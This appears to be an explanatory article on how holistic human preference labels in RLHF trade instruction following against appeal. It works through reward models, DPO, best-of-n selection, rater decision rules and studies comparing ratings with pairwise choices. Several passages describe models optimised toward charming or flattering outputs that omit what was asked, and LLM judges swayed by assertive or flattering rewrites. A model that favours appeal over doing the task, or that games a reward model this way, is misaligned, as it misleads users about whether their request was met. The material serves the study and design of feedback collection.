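# How holistic preference labels trade off instruction following against appeal

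## What a holistic preference label is and how it becomes a training signal

A holistic preference label records which of two outputs a person likes better overall. The person, called a rater or annotator, reads a request and two answers to it, then picks one without giving reasons. Companies that build generative models, which write text or make images on request, collect many of these labels and use them to shape what the models produce. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

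Developers collect holistic preference labels late in the training of a language model. They first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written as examples. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that these examples are expensive to collect, and that nobody can easily write down the one correct answer when tone, politeness or creativity matters. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers ask for comparisons.

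An overall comparison covers every attribute of an output at once, where an attribute is anything that differs between outputs and that a person can judge, such as accuracy, length or beauty. Some attributes concern instruction following, which is how far the output does what the request asked (for images, researchers also call this prompt fidelity). Others, such as polish, warmth, confidence and flattery, make up its appeal, which is whatever makes an output attractive whether or not it does what was asked. Often one output is better on both counts, and the rater doesn't have to choose between them. When the more attractive output follows the request less closely, raters have to give up some of one to get more of the other, and their choices teach the model how much to give up.

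### A request, two answers and one choice

Suppose someone asks a language model for a plain-text notice of at most 50 words that gives the closing date for grant applications. The request has three requirements. Answer A meets all three in two flat sentences. Answer B is warm and well written, and it makes the reader want to apply, but it leaves out the date. With appeal scored from 0 to 10, the two answers compare as follows.

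| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | yes | yes |
| At most 50 words | yes | yes |
| Gives the closing date | yes | no |
| Appeal, out of 10 | 5 | 9 |

A rater sees the request and both answers, without the table, and chooses. The question can take several forms, which the researcher Nathan Lambert describes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same title). In an early interface at the AI company Anthropic, the rater held a conversation with the model and then chose between two possible replies. Some projects use a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Others use an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one answer. Midjourney, a company whose model makes images from text, shows its users several images for each prompt and trains on which one they select.

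Much of this detail is lost before training. Lambert notes that even when raters answer on an eight-point scale, developers commonly record only which output they preferred. A slight preference for B and a strong one are then recorded the same way. The record is also purely relative, so both answers may be good or both may be wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model

Developers cannot ask a rater about every answer a model might write, so they train a reward model to predict the rater's choice between answers nobody has compared. The reward model gives each answer one number. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 relates these numbers to the rater's choices.

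Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives the modern version in two steps. Give every item a positive strength p, and let the chance that a judge prefers A to B be A's share of the total:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network most naturally puts out numbers of any size, negative ones included, so write each strength as p = exp(r), where r is a score without limits. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

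P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 0.50 when the scores are equal, and for the higher-scoring response it rises to 0.73 with a lead of one point, 0.88 with two, and 0.95 with three. Adding a hundred to every score changes none of these probabilities, so *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. It recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, on whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies, and on the behaviour it leads to.

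For the notice, suppose the score is 3 points for each requirement met plus 1 for each point of appeal. A gets 9 + 5 = 14 and B gets 6 + 9 = 15. Under the formula, a rater has a 0.73 chance of picking B and a 0.27 chance of picking A.

In practice the weights are unknown, and developers work backwards from the labels to find them. They usually start from a language model, remove its final layer, and put in its place a small component with a single number as output. Training then adjusts the whole network so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

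−log P(chosen over rejected)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the label favors B and 1.31 if it favors A, so a label that contradicts the scores changes the model more than one that matches them.

Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Here, B scores 1 lower than A on the closing date and 4 higher on appeal. Both answers are in plain text and short enough, so the comparison gives no information about how much weight those two requirements should have. If the rater prefers B, one round of training with a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight on the date from 3 to 2.97 and raises the weight on appeal from 1 to 1.11. The predicted chance of B rises from 0.73 to 0.81. Any label for B changes the weights in these directions, whatever the rater's reason for preferring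 it.

A real reward model works with thousands of learned features, and none of them has to correspond to what a person would call "gives the date". The updates from different pairs also partly offset each other, but the same principle applies. The model still relies on the premise that one number per output is enough to account for people's choices, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes as a strong assumption. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It worked in early RLHF and has remained in use.

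Some developers have tried to keep more of what raters report. For its language model Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss, so that a strong preference required a wider gap in scores than a weak one. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale. Even with a margin, the training signal reflects how much better one response seemed to the rater, but not why.

### From scores to behaviour

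Developers have three common ways to turn preferences into outputs, and they differ in how far they magnify a small lead.

**Reinforcement learning.** The generative model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for years the standard one was proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers a little more likely. Pushed without restraint, the model can drift into odd outputs that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the version they started with, and maximise

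average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the best possible solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/τ).

For example, a model that can write only A or B might start out writing each half the time. If τ is 1, the tuned model writes B 73 percent of the time, which matches the raters' own split. If τ is 0.5, it writes B 88 percent of the time, and if τ is 0.1, more than 99.99 percent. The reward gap is one point in all three cases, and the raters chose A more than a quarter of the time. Yet with the weakest penalty, the model's notices almost never include the closing date.

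**Direct preference optimization**, or DPO, does not use a separate reward model. Solving the equation just given for the reward yields τ times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the request. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the generative model to make the recorded choices probable. A label for B thus raises the model's probability of writing B relative to A, compared with the model before training. DPO is much simpler to run, but it rests on the same two assumptions, a single hidden score for each output and the Bradley–Terry link from scores to choices, so it does not remove the trade-off between date and charm.

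In **best-of-n selection**, the model writes n answers to one request, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. As Lambert explains in the textbook, this leaves the underlying model unchanged; if developers then fine-tune it on the winning answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a one-point lead is as good as a fifty-point lead. If a model writes notices like A four times out of five and notices like B the rest of the time, the chance of at least one B is 83 percent in eight attempts and 97 percent in sixteen. Whenever a B appears, it wins, 15 to 14. The user therefore usually receives a notice without the date, even though the model usually includes it.

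Image generators are trained in much the same way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) names ImageReward and the Human Preference Score as reward models that guide text-to-image systems, and describes their output as dense aesthetic signals. The equivalent of the missing date would be an attractive picture of two dogs when the prompt asked for three.

### Four rules for choosing between the answers

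The 3-to-1 weights were an assumption about how the rater decides. Psychologists and economists who study choices between options with several attributes distinguish a number of rules that a person might follow, four of which matter here.

The scores of 14 and 15 come from a *weighted sum*, which Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) call the weighted additive rule in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*. The rule multiplies each attribute's value by its importance, adds the products, and selects the option with the highest total. It is compensatory, meaning that enough of one attribute makes up for a lack of another. Here, B wins because its four extra points of appeal outweigh the three it loses for the missing date.

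A person who follows a *lexicographic* rule compares the options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Suppose the number of requirements met comes first and appeal second. A meets three and B meets two, so A wins, even if B's appeal rises to 10 and A's sinks to 0. The rule is non-compensatory, meaning that no amount of one attribute makes up for failure on another. This can look silly when the difference is small. With a 50-word limit, a very appealing notice of 51 words would lose to a dull one of 50. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, find the rule unreasonable mainly in such marginal cases, and recall a remedy that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1969, which is to ignore any difference on the leading attribute that falls below a set threshold. One extra word would plausibly fall below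 it, but omitting the deadline from a notice meant to announce it would not.

Under a *conjunctive* rule, the rater sets a minimum for every attribute and rejects any option that misses one. Suppose the minimum is meeting all three requirements and scoring at least 4 on appeal. A passes and B fails on the date, so the rater chooses A. If the rater required an appeal of 6, A would fail too, but an interface without a tie option would still make the rater choose one, even if they had no preference.

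*Elimination by aspects* also uses cutoffs, but applies them one attribute at a time. In the version that Payne and colleagues describe, the person starts with the most important attribute, discards every option below the cutoff, moves to the next attribute, and stops when one option is left. If the requirements come first, in any order, the plain-text requirement and the word limit remove neither answer, and the date requirement removes B, so the choice is again A.

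In Tversky's original 1972 theory, as Kohli and Jedidi (2015) restate it in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, the order of aspects is random. At each stage the person draws an aspect with a probability proportional to its weight, ignoring aspects that all the remaining options share. For the notice, this leaves two aspects to draw from, "gives the date", which only A has, and something like "appeal of 8 or more", which only B has. If their weights are 3 and 4, the person chooses A three times in seven and B four times in seven. A fixed order that put appeal first would always give B. So A wins under the lexicographic rule and under elimination by aspects because the requirements come first, and a rater who follows either rule with other priorities could just as well choose B.

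### What nobody can recover from the label

Suppose the label is B. The rater may have used a weighted sum, noticing that the date was missing, minding a little, and still liking B better overall. Or the rater may firmly believe that instructions come first but have missed the omission. Both notices were short and pleasant and seemed to do the job equally well, so this rater chose the more appealing one, but would have rejected B on a closer reading. The label is the same in both cases, so training pushes the model away from including the date and towards charm either way.

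A label for A is no easier to interpret. A lexicographic rater would choose A, but so would a rater who uses a weighted sum with 5 points per requirement, which puts A ahead 20 to 19. Telling these raters apart requires changing the answers. If A's appeal were 3 instead of 5, the weighted-sum rater would prefer B, 19 to 18, while the lexicographic rater would still choose A.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) argues that a single overall score is appealingly simple but obscures how annotators reached their decision, including any compromises they made. A rater also may not follow a single rule. According to Payne and colleagues, the same person switches between compensatory and non-compensatory strategies depending on factors such as time pressure and the number of options, and the format of the question can change how much each attribute counts. Lambert,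 in *Lecture 8*, lists the interface and the framing of the comparison among the things that a reward model compresses into one number, along with helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length.

Pooling many raters' choices does not by itself show why they prefer one notice. Suppose 100 people compare the two notices and 73 choose B. They may all weigh the date against the charm in the same way, and the split may be the random variation that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a one-point gap. Or 73 people may have overlooked the missing date, while the 27 who noticed it all chose A. In the first case, people have accepted a trade, and a model that leaves out the date gives most of them what they prefer. In the second, no one who noticed the missing date chose B. The fitted gap is one point in both cases, and asking another thousand people the same question would only measure it more precisely.

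## Choosing how to put the question to raters

The gap between the two notices' scores can change with the question raters are asked. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people weigh attributes differently depending on whether they choose between two options, score them one at a time, or adjust one until it equals the other. A modest change in weights would be enough for notice A to win, because the date's weight would only have to rise from three points to more than four.

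### Choosing and matching

People can express a preference by choice, which means picking one of the options on offer, or by matching, which means filling in a missing value so that two options become equally attractive. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) gives the example of asking people what chance of winning $750 is as attractive as a one in ten chance of winning $2,500. Someone who answers "one in four" should choose the $750 gamble when the odds of winning $750 are better than that, and the $2,500 gamble when they are worse. The standard theory of choice assumes that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference, an assumption economists call procedure invariance.

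People systematically depart from this assumption by favoring the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when they choose than when they match. Psychologists call this the prominence effect and the most important attribute the prominent one.

A matching question about the notice would ask raters how appealing an undated notice must be to equal A. A rater with the 3-to-1 weights would answer 8 out of 10, and so should have no preference between A and an undated notice with an appeal of 8. But if the date is the prominent attribute, the prominence effect implies that most such raters will choose A.

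*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of experiment with 1,348 people, of whom 1,217 were members of the Swedish public and the rest were experts on setting priorities in health care. In one scenario, about a thousand cancer patients would die within a year without treatment. Two treatments worked equally well, but one killed 1 percent of patients and cost 1,000,000 Swedish kronor per patient, while the other killed nobody. Participants wrote the price that would make the two treatments equally attractive. After some unrelated questions, they saw both treatments again, with their own price filled in for the safer one, and chose between them.

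If the prices had reflected what people wanted, the choices should have split about evenly. Instead, 90 percent of the public and 81 percent of the experts took the safer treatment. In a second scenario, with a 2 percent risk of paralysis, the figures were 94 and 86 percent.

The analysis excluded anyone who had priced the safer treatment no higher than the riskier one, which cut the public sample in the cancer scenario from 1,217 to 660. Everyone also did the matching first. The design shows how many people lean towards safety, but not how much extra they would pay before changing their minds. Persson and colleagues suspect that the effect would be weaker if both treatments carried some risk, because avoiding harm completely is an especially good reason for a choice. A missing date is all-or-nothing in the same way, unlike a notice that runs one word over the limit.

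Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, had people judge pairs of options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People favored the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose between the options or said how strongly they preferred one, less often when they rated the options, and least often when they matched them or named a monetary value. They think qualitative tasks prompt people to ask which option is better on the more important attribute, while quantitative tasks prompt them to work out how much of one attribute they would trade for another.

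Strength-of-preference judgements therefore belong in the same category as choices. Some developers ask for these judgements on five-point or eight-point scales. If the result carries over to model outputs, a finer scale of this kind records more about how strongly raters feel, but they still weigh instruction following against appeal about as they would in a simple choice.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) offers a different explanation, based on the person's goal. People give the prominent attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. Three studies supported this account and extended the effect to other methods that decision analysts use to measure preferences. Persson and colleagues add that people want to be able to defend a choice, and "it was safer" is easier to defend than "it was cheaper by enough". All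 of these accounts imply that the prominent attribute gets more weight in an ordinary preference label, since the rater is trying to tell two answers apart and has to choose one.

### Seeing one option or two

The number of options people see at once also matters, even when they give the same kind of answer. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller, undamaged dictionary. The difference between these separate offers was weak by itself (p = 0.1), but the reversal between formats was highly significant.

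Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while everybody knows that a torn cover is a defect. An attribute is hard to evaluate when a person can't tell how good a value is without something to compare it with. Someone who sees only one dictionary has to rely mostly on the cover, but people who see both learn that 10,000 is the smaller number, so the number of entries starts to affect their judgment.

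To test this, Hsee changed what people knew and kept the options the same. Another 202 students priced CD players that held several discs. One had less distortion (0.003 percent against 0.01 percent) and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Most students had little idea what a good distortion figure would be. Those who saw both players offered more for the one with less distortion, while those who saw only one offered more if it was the one that held more discs. Hsee told a further group that distortion on most models ranges from 0.002 to 0.012 percent. The reversal disappeared, and the player with less distortion got higher offers in both formats. Knowing the range should not make anyone care more about sound, so a difference in importance cannot explain this change.

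People can judge badly when they see only one option. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw a single set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set that had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many such reversals. So it would be a mistake to treat either a single-item rating or a side-by-side choice as the rater's real opinion and the other as a distortion of it.

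When people compare two options side by side, they also give more weight to information that is available for both. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people to compare pairs of students and judge their likely college grades. Both students had a score on one shared measure, such as English skills, and each had a score on a different second measure, such as quantitative aptitude for one and need to achieve success for the other. Across five experiments, a measure had more influence on people's judgments when both students had a score on it than when only one did.

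Comparing two English scores takes less effort than comparing an aptitude score with a motivation score, and Slovic and MacPhillamy think this led people to overweight the shared measure. Warning people against this made no difference, nor did giving them the correct answers along with rewards for accuracy. More recently, Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood modelled how the format of attribute values directs people's attention, and tested the model in two online choice experiments with 954 adults (*Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, 2024).

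### What this predicts for preference labels

None of these experiments used the outputs of generative models, so applying their results to preference labels is an inference. The results also do not all agree.

If raters believe that doing what was asked matters most, that attribute is the prominent one, and a choice between the two notices should favor A more often than a comparison of ratings would. But which attribute is prominent depends on the situation. A rater who thinks the job is to pick the notice they would rather read may treat charm as the main thing, and then a choice would favor B more often than ratings would.

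Raters also have to notice the failure. A rater must read and remember the request, then check for the date, to find that B lacks it, while B's warmth is obvious on a first reading. Suppose nine in ten raters who check for the date choose A, and all those who don't check choose B. If 40 percent check, A receives 36 percent of the labels, and a reward model that fits those labels scores B 0.58 points higher than A.

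Evaluability suggests that having raters score notices one at a time would favor instruction following more than having them choose between two. Charm is hard to judge in isolation. A rater who sees only A may find it adequate, and think it dull only after seeing B next to it. But a rater can find the missing date in B without seeing A, by checking B against the request. So a rater who checks will mark B down in either format, but B's charm should count for more when the two are side by side.

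Judging each response separately has drawbacks too. A rater who sees a date in response A may look for one in B and notice an omission they would have missed reading B by itself. Some instructions are also hard to judge from one response. If the prompt asks for a detailed answer, a rater may not know how much detail was possible until they see a fuller answer.

Research on shared attributes suggests that appeal has another advantage. Any two written answers have a tone, a length and a level of polish, so a rater can compare them directly on these. Their contents may be harder to compare because they can cover different things. One answer to a question about visiting a museum might give the ticket prices and the other the opening hours, and weighing these against each other takes more thought. Putting a list of what the request asked for beside the answers could help, because the rater could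 then mark each answer yes or no on every requirement.

### Comparisons and ratings of model outputs

Nobody seems to have tested the prominence effect directly on model outputs. A test could copy the health-care study by having raters first say how appealing an undated notice must be to match A, and later choose between A and a notice at exactly that level. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compared ratings with choices.

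In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and pairwise choices for answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. One group of crowd workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another chose between two answers or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and left room for personal judgement. Bansal and colleagues then turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and compared these with the workers' choices on 500 pairs.

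| Ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, but choosers had a favorite | 27.5% |
| Choosers called it equal, but ratings differed | 17.5% |
| Favored opposite answers | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and choices disagree on about 60 percent of pairs, which makes the two formats look further apart than they are. In three quarters of those disagreements, only one of the formats produced a tie. People who answer the same question also disagree often. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the combined choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7 percent. Scored the same way, ratings and choices agree about 63 percent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because combining several people's answers removes some noise, but much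 of the 60 percent could be ordinary disagreement between people.

The results after training are better evidence of a systematic difference. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, this time using labels from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. Human judges then compared the selected answers with those from a stronger model. When the judges chose between answers, selecting with the ratings-trained reward model raised the win rate from 33.9 to 39.2 percent, and selecting with the choice-trained one raised it to 45.1 percent. When the judges rated answers singly, the ratings-trained model raised the win rate by 5 points and the choice-trained model by 4.3, so training on choices no longer had an advantage. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of question may therefore overestimate the improvement.

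This doesn't settle which format favors instruction following. In one example, the prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words and set many other conditions. One answer was short and met some of them. The other was a rambling story about two people and an orange that broke almost all of them. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the story, one of them because it managed to be a riddle while the other answer was "kind of boring in comparison". People who scored each answer separately listed the broken instructions, and gave the story 2, 1 and 2 and the shorter answer 4, 4 and 5. We would expect this from evaluability, but it is a single case, and the same paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people favor denser answers when scoring them separately and more accurate ones when comparing them.

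Developers also use language models as judges to produce preference labels, and these judges show a clearer pattern. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave all factual claims unchanged, even wrong ones. The rewriting reversed about 35 percent of verdicts when the judge compared the answers, but only 9 percent when it scored them one at a time.

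In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues tested instruction following. Each request had three formatting instructions that a program could check, and the judge was told to assess only whether the answers followed them. One answer followed all three, and the other broke one, two or three of them. With plain answers, the judge generally identified the compliant one through both comparisons and single scores, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of single scores hardly changed.

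This problem is similar to that of the two notices, with a confident tone in place of charm. However, the judges were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all now well behind the leading systems. A person who forgets to look for the date and a model whose verdict is affected by tone may fail for different reasons, so the 35 and 9 percent figures should not be read as estimates for human raters.

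### What comparisons and ratings each do well

One reason developers rely on side-by-side choices, even though they are so open to influence, is that people agree more when they compare than when they give scores. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured this with 15 experts on Chinese painting and 150 works, split evenly among flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. Five experts judged each category. They scored every painting in it from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, and also compared paintings in pairs on each of these, with ties allowed.

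Zhao and colleagues had the same experts rate and compare the same paintings, which avoids a weakness of the study by Bansal and colleagues, where different people did the rating and the choosing. They turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the five rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and attribute, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective attributes such as artistic conception. One problem with ratings, which comparisons avoid, is that two experts who think equally well of a painting may give it different scores.

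The comparisons took far more work, since each expert made 3,060 of them and only 250 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgements, so quantity does not explain it.

Ratings supplied a fixed scale, which comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues picked paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on and used them to tie the rankings to the 1-to-5 scale. Two statistical methods then gave nearly identical scores. Without these reference paintings, the two methods' scores agreed less closely.

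The study shows that comparison is a more consistent way to measure appeal and craft. Its limitation for preference labels is that it could not measure instruction following, because there was no request to judge the paintings against.

### Decisions for the label designer

The choice between comparison and rating depends on what the label is for. A comparison is probably more useful for learning which of two compliant notices reads better. A rater checking whether a notice gives the closing date needs only that notice and the request, and a more charming second notice is a distraction. A designer can also show both answers together and ask for a score on each, but this is not the same as having each rated alone. When Bansal and colleagues tried it, the paired scores implied a different preference from the separate scores on 58 percent of pairs, although ordinary disagreement between raters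 probably also accounts for part of that difference.

The wording of a question can change which attribute raters treat as most important. "Which do you like better?" encourages them to judge appeal, while "Which better does what the request asked?" directs their attention to the instructions. (The face-ranking experiment in the section on image generators also bears on wording.) A general reminder may not be enough. In the formatting experiment, a confident tone still swayed judges who had been explicitly told to consider only the format, and the people who compared students kept overweighting the shared score after a warning. A narrow question such as "Does the notice give the closing date?" leaves less room for appeal to affect the answer, and a later section describes protocols for collecting such answers separately.

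Ratings also need a scale that raters can use. Hsee's results with CD players suggest that a little information about the usual range can partly replace a side-by-side comparison. A designer could show raters a few sample notices with agreed scores before they begin, so that someone who sees only A knows roughly what a 5 for appeal looks like.

The time raters have affects whether they check compliance at all. Counting words or looking for a missing date takes effort, while noticing warmth takes almost none, so a rater in a hurry tends to have better information about appeal than about compliance. Payne and colleagues found that time pressure can also change the rule people use to decide. Payment may matter for the same reason. Bansal and colleagues paid their annotators $18 an hour, which gives less reason to rush than a fee for each comparison would. A designer who wants raters to check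 three requirements should time a careful rater checking them and base the workload on that time.

Ties need more thought than they usually get. Bansal and colleagues gave human raters the option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", which discourages ties and puts two excellent answers in the same category as two useless ones. They then dropped tied pairs when training the reward model on choices, since the usual loss function requires a preferred answer. Tripathi and colleagues had language models judge pairs of answers that followed every instruction equally well. The models declared ties in only 2 to 7 percent of cases when comparing the answers directly, but gave identical scores in 85 to 93 percent when scoring each answer separately.

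Forcing raters to choose does little harm when both notices meet all the requirements, because appeal is then a reasonable way to decide. But when both omit the date, training rewards the more appealing notice even though it fails a requirement. Separate options for "both acceptable" and "both unacceptable" would distinguish these cases. The designer could still ask which of two acceptable notices the rater prefers, and could leave unacceptable pairs out of the training data or use them as examples of what to avoid.

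The easiest thing to change is the order of items on the screen. Bansal and colleagues put the instruction above the answers in both formats but did not test whether this helps. There is reason to expect that it would, because a rater who has just read "plain text, at most 50 words, give the closing date" knows what to look for before seeing how appealing B is. A rater who reads the notices first may already have a favorite and would then have to find a fault in it. Raters may still not check the notices against the request, so a designer might also keep the request visible while they decide, or ask them for the closing date before letting them choose.

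## Estimating which attributes decide people's judgements of text answers

Thousands of labels on different pairs can show which attributes tend to go with winning, though one label for notice B doesn't show why the rater chose it. Winning answers vary in length and in how closely they follow the request, and an analyst can look for the attribute weights that best account for all the choices together. Researchers have tried this on chat answers, summaries and product descriptions. They disagree about whether people like long answers, and few measured instruction following.

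### Regressing overall scores on separate judgements

In one method, some raters score each output overall, while others judge the same outputs attribute by attribute. The analyst then fits a regression to estimate how much each attribute raises or lowers the overall score.

Hosking and colleagues did this with 900 outputs, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers checked each output for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, stating something false, or breaking a format or length requirement in the prompt. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated a weight for each error, which is the average number of points an output loses when it contains that error and is otherwise the same. They used Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and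 sets the weakest ones to exactly zero.

### Adding attributes to the Bradley–Terry formula

When the labels are choices between two answers, analysts can put the attributes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by giving each one a strength that accounts for its wins and losses. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group behind the site, adds terms for style, so that the predicted chance of a win becomes

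P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Here β(A) and β(B) are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers, each z is the difference between the answers on one style feature, and each γ is the weight on that feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their total. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. A final rescaling makes the weights comparable.

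The weight on length was 0.249. Because the formula adds up log odds, being longer by one unit on the rescaled measure multiplies an answer's odds of winning by exp(0.249), or 1.28. Between two equally strong models, with other style features equal, that raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent.

We can read the weights assumed for the two notices in the same way. Three points for the date multiply A's odds by 20, and four extra points of appeal multiply B's odds by 55. The odds therefore favour B by 55 to 20, or about 2.7 to 1, which gives B the 0.73 chance of being preferred worked out in the first section.

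Controlling for style changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis of the same site, reported almost the same weight on length, 0.238, and small effects for tone, from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones.

However, this method gives little information about instruction following. A model that reliably does what people ask gets a higher β, but so does a model that knows more or reasons better, and the formula has no separate term for any of these. An analyst can use it to estimate roughly how much length affects people's judgements, but not how much a closing date does.

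### How fitted weights can mislead

The effects of attributes that occur together are hard to separate. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the weight on lists was 0.111, and when it added length the weight fell to 0.031. Longer answers contain more lists, so the first weight included some of the effect of length. The weight on length may also include the effects of other attributes. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer to a hard question both longer and better. Instruction following could be another, because an answer that meets ten requirements will usually be longer than one that meets six.

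A regression gives little or no weight to attributes that rarely vary, however much people care about them. In the regression by Hosking and colleagues, only the four rarest of the ten error types had a weight of zero, and each appeared in fewer than 1 percent of outputs. Harmful content was one of the four, and Hosking and colleagues doubt that people are indifferent to it.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways in which the answers in a dataset differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer people chose. It compares two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss the subject. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed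 to express diverse values, so they differed more in content. Neither dataset can show a preference about something that its answers have in common, just as comparing notices A and B gives no information about the weight on plain text.

Most studies since 2023 have had a language model judge the attributes because human judges are expensive, but the model makes mistakes, and even random mistakes shrink the fitted weights. Suppose that, between two equally charming notices, people choose the one with the date 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1.39. If the model mislabels which notice gives the date in 15 percent of pairs, people choose the notice labelled as giving the date only 71 percent of the time. The fitted weight is then 0.90, which understates the date's importance by about a third.

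Mistakes that depend on appeal do more damage. If a confident tone misleads the judge, as it misled the judges Tripathi and colleagues tested, an analyst might record the charming notice as compliant and then attribute its win to compliance instead of charm.

An analyst can also mistake a difference between models for the effect of an attribute. If a model gives excellent advice and also flatters its users, it will win often, and its answers will be more flattering than its opponents'. An analyst who pools all the votes will then attribute wins to flattery that were due to the advice. Giving each model its own strength, as in the formula above, largely fixes this, because the weight on flattery then depends on whether a model wins more often when it flatters more than it usually does.

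### Changing one attribute on purpose

Researchers can avoid much of this by editing the answers. They could write each notice with and without the date, keep the warmth the same, and measure how much the votes change. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind because its own analysis was observational.

It is hard to change only one attribute of an answer. To study tone, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5 percent to 24 percent. Raters also tended to see answers in simple language as less assertive. Hosking and colleagues set the refusals aside and checked 300 examples of each error themselves to distinguish changes in the answers from changes in what raters noticed.

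Experiments can also test whether fitted weights predict judgements. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimated weights for 29 attributes from Chatbot Arena votes, then told several models to display either the three highest-weighted attributes or the three lowest. Two of the researchers compared the results with reference answers on 80 requests. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 24 percent of comparisons without these instructions, 25 percent with the highest-weighted attributes and 4 percent with the lowest. GPT-4-Turbo won 50, 50 and 35 percent, respectively. The weights were better at predicting what these two judges would dislike than what they would like.

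### Looking for a single impression behind several ratings

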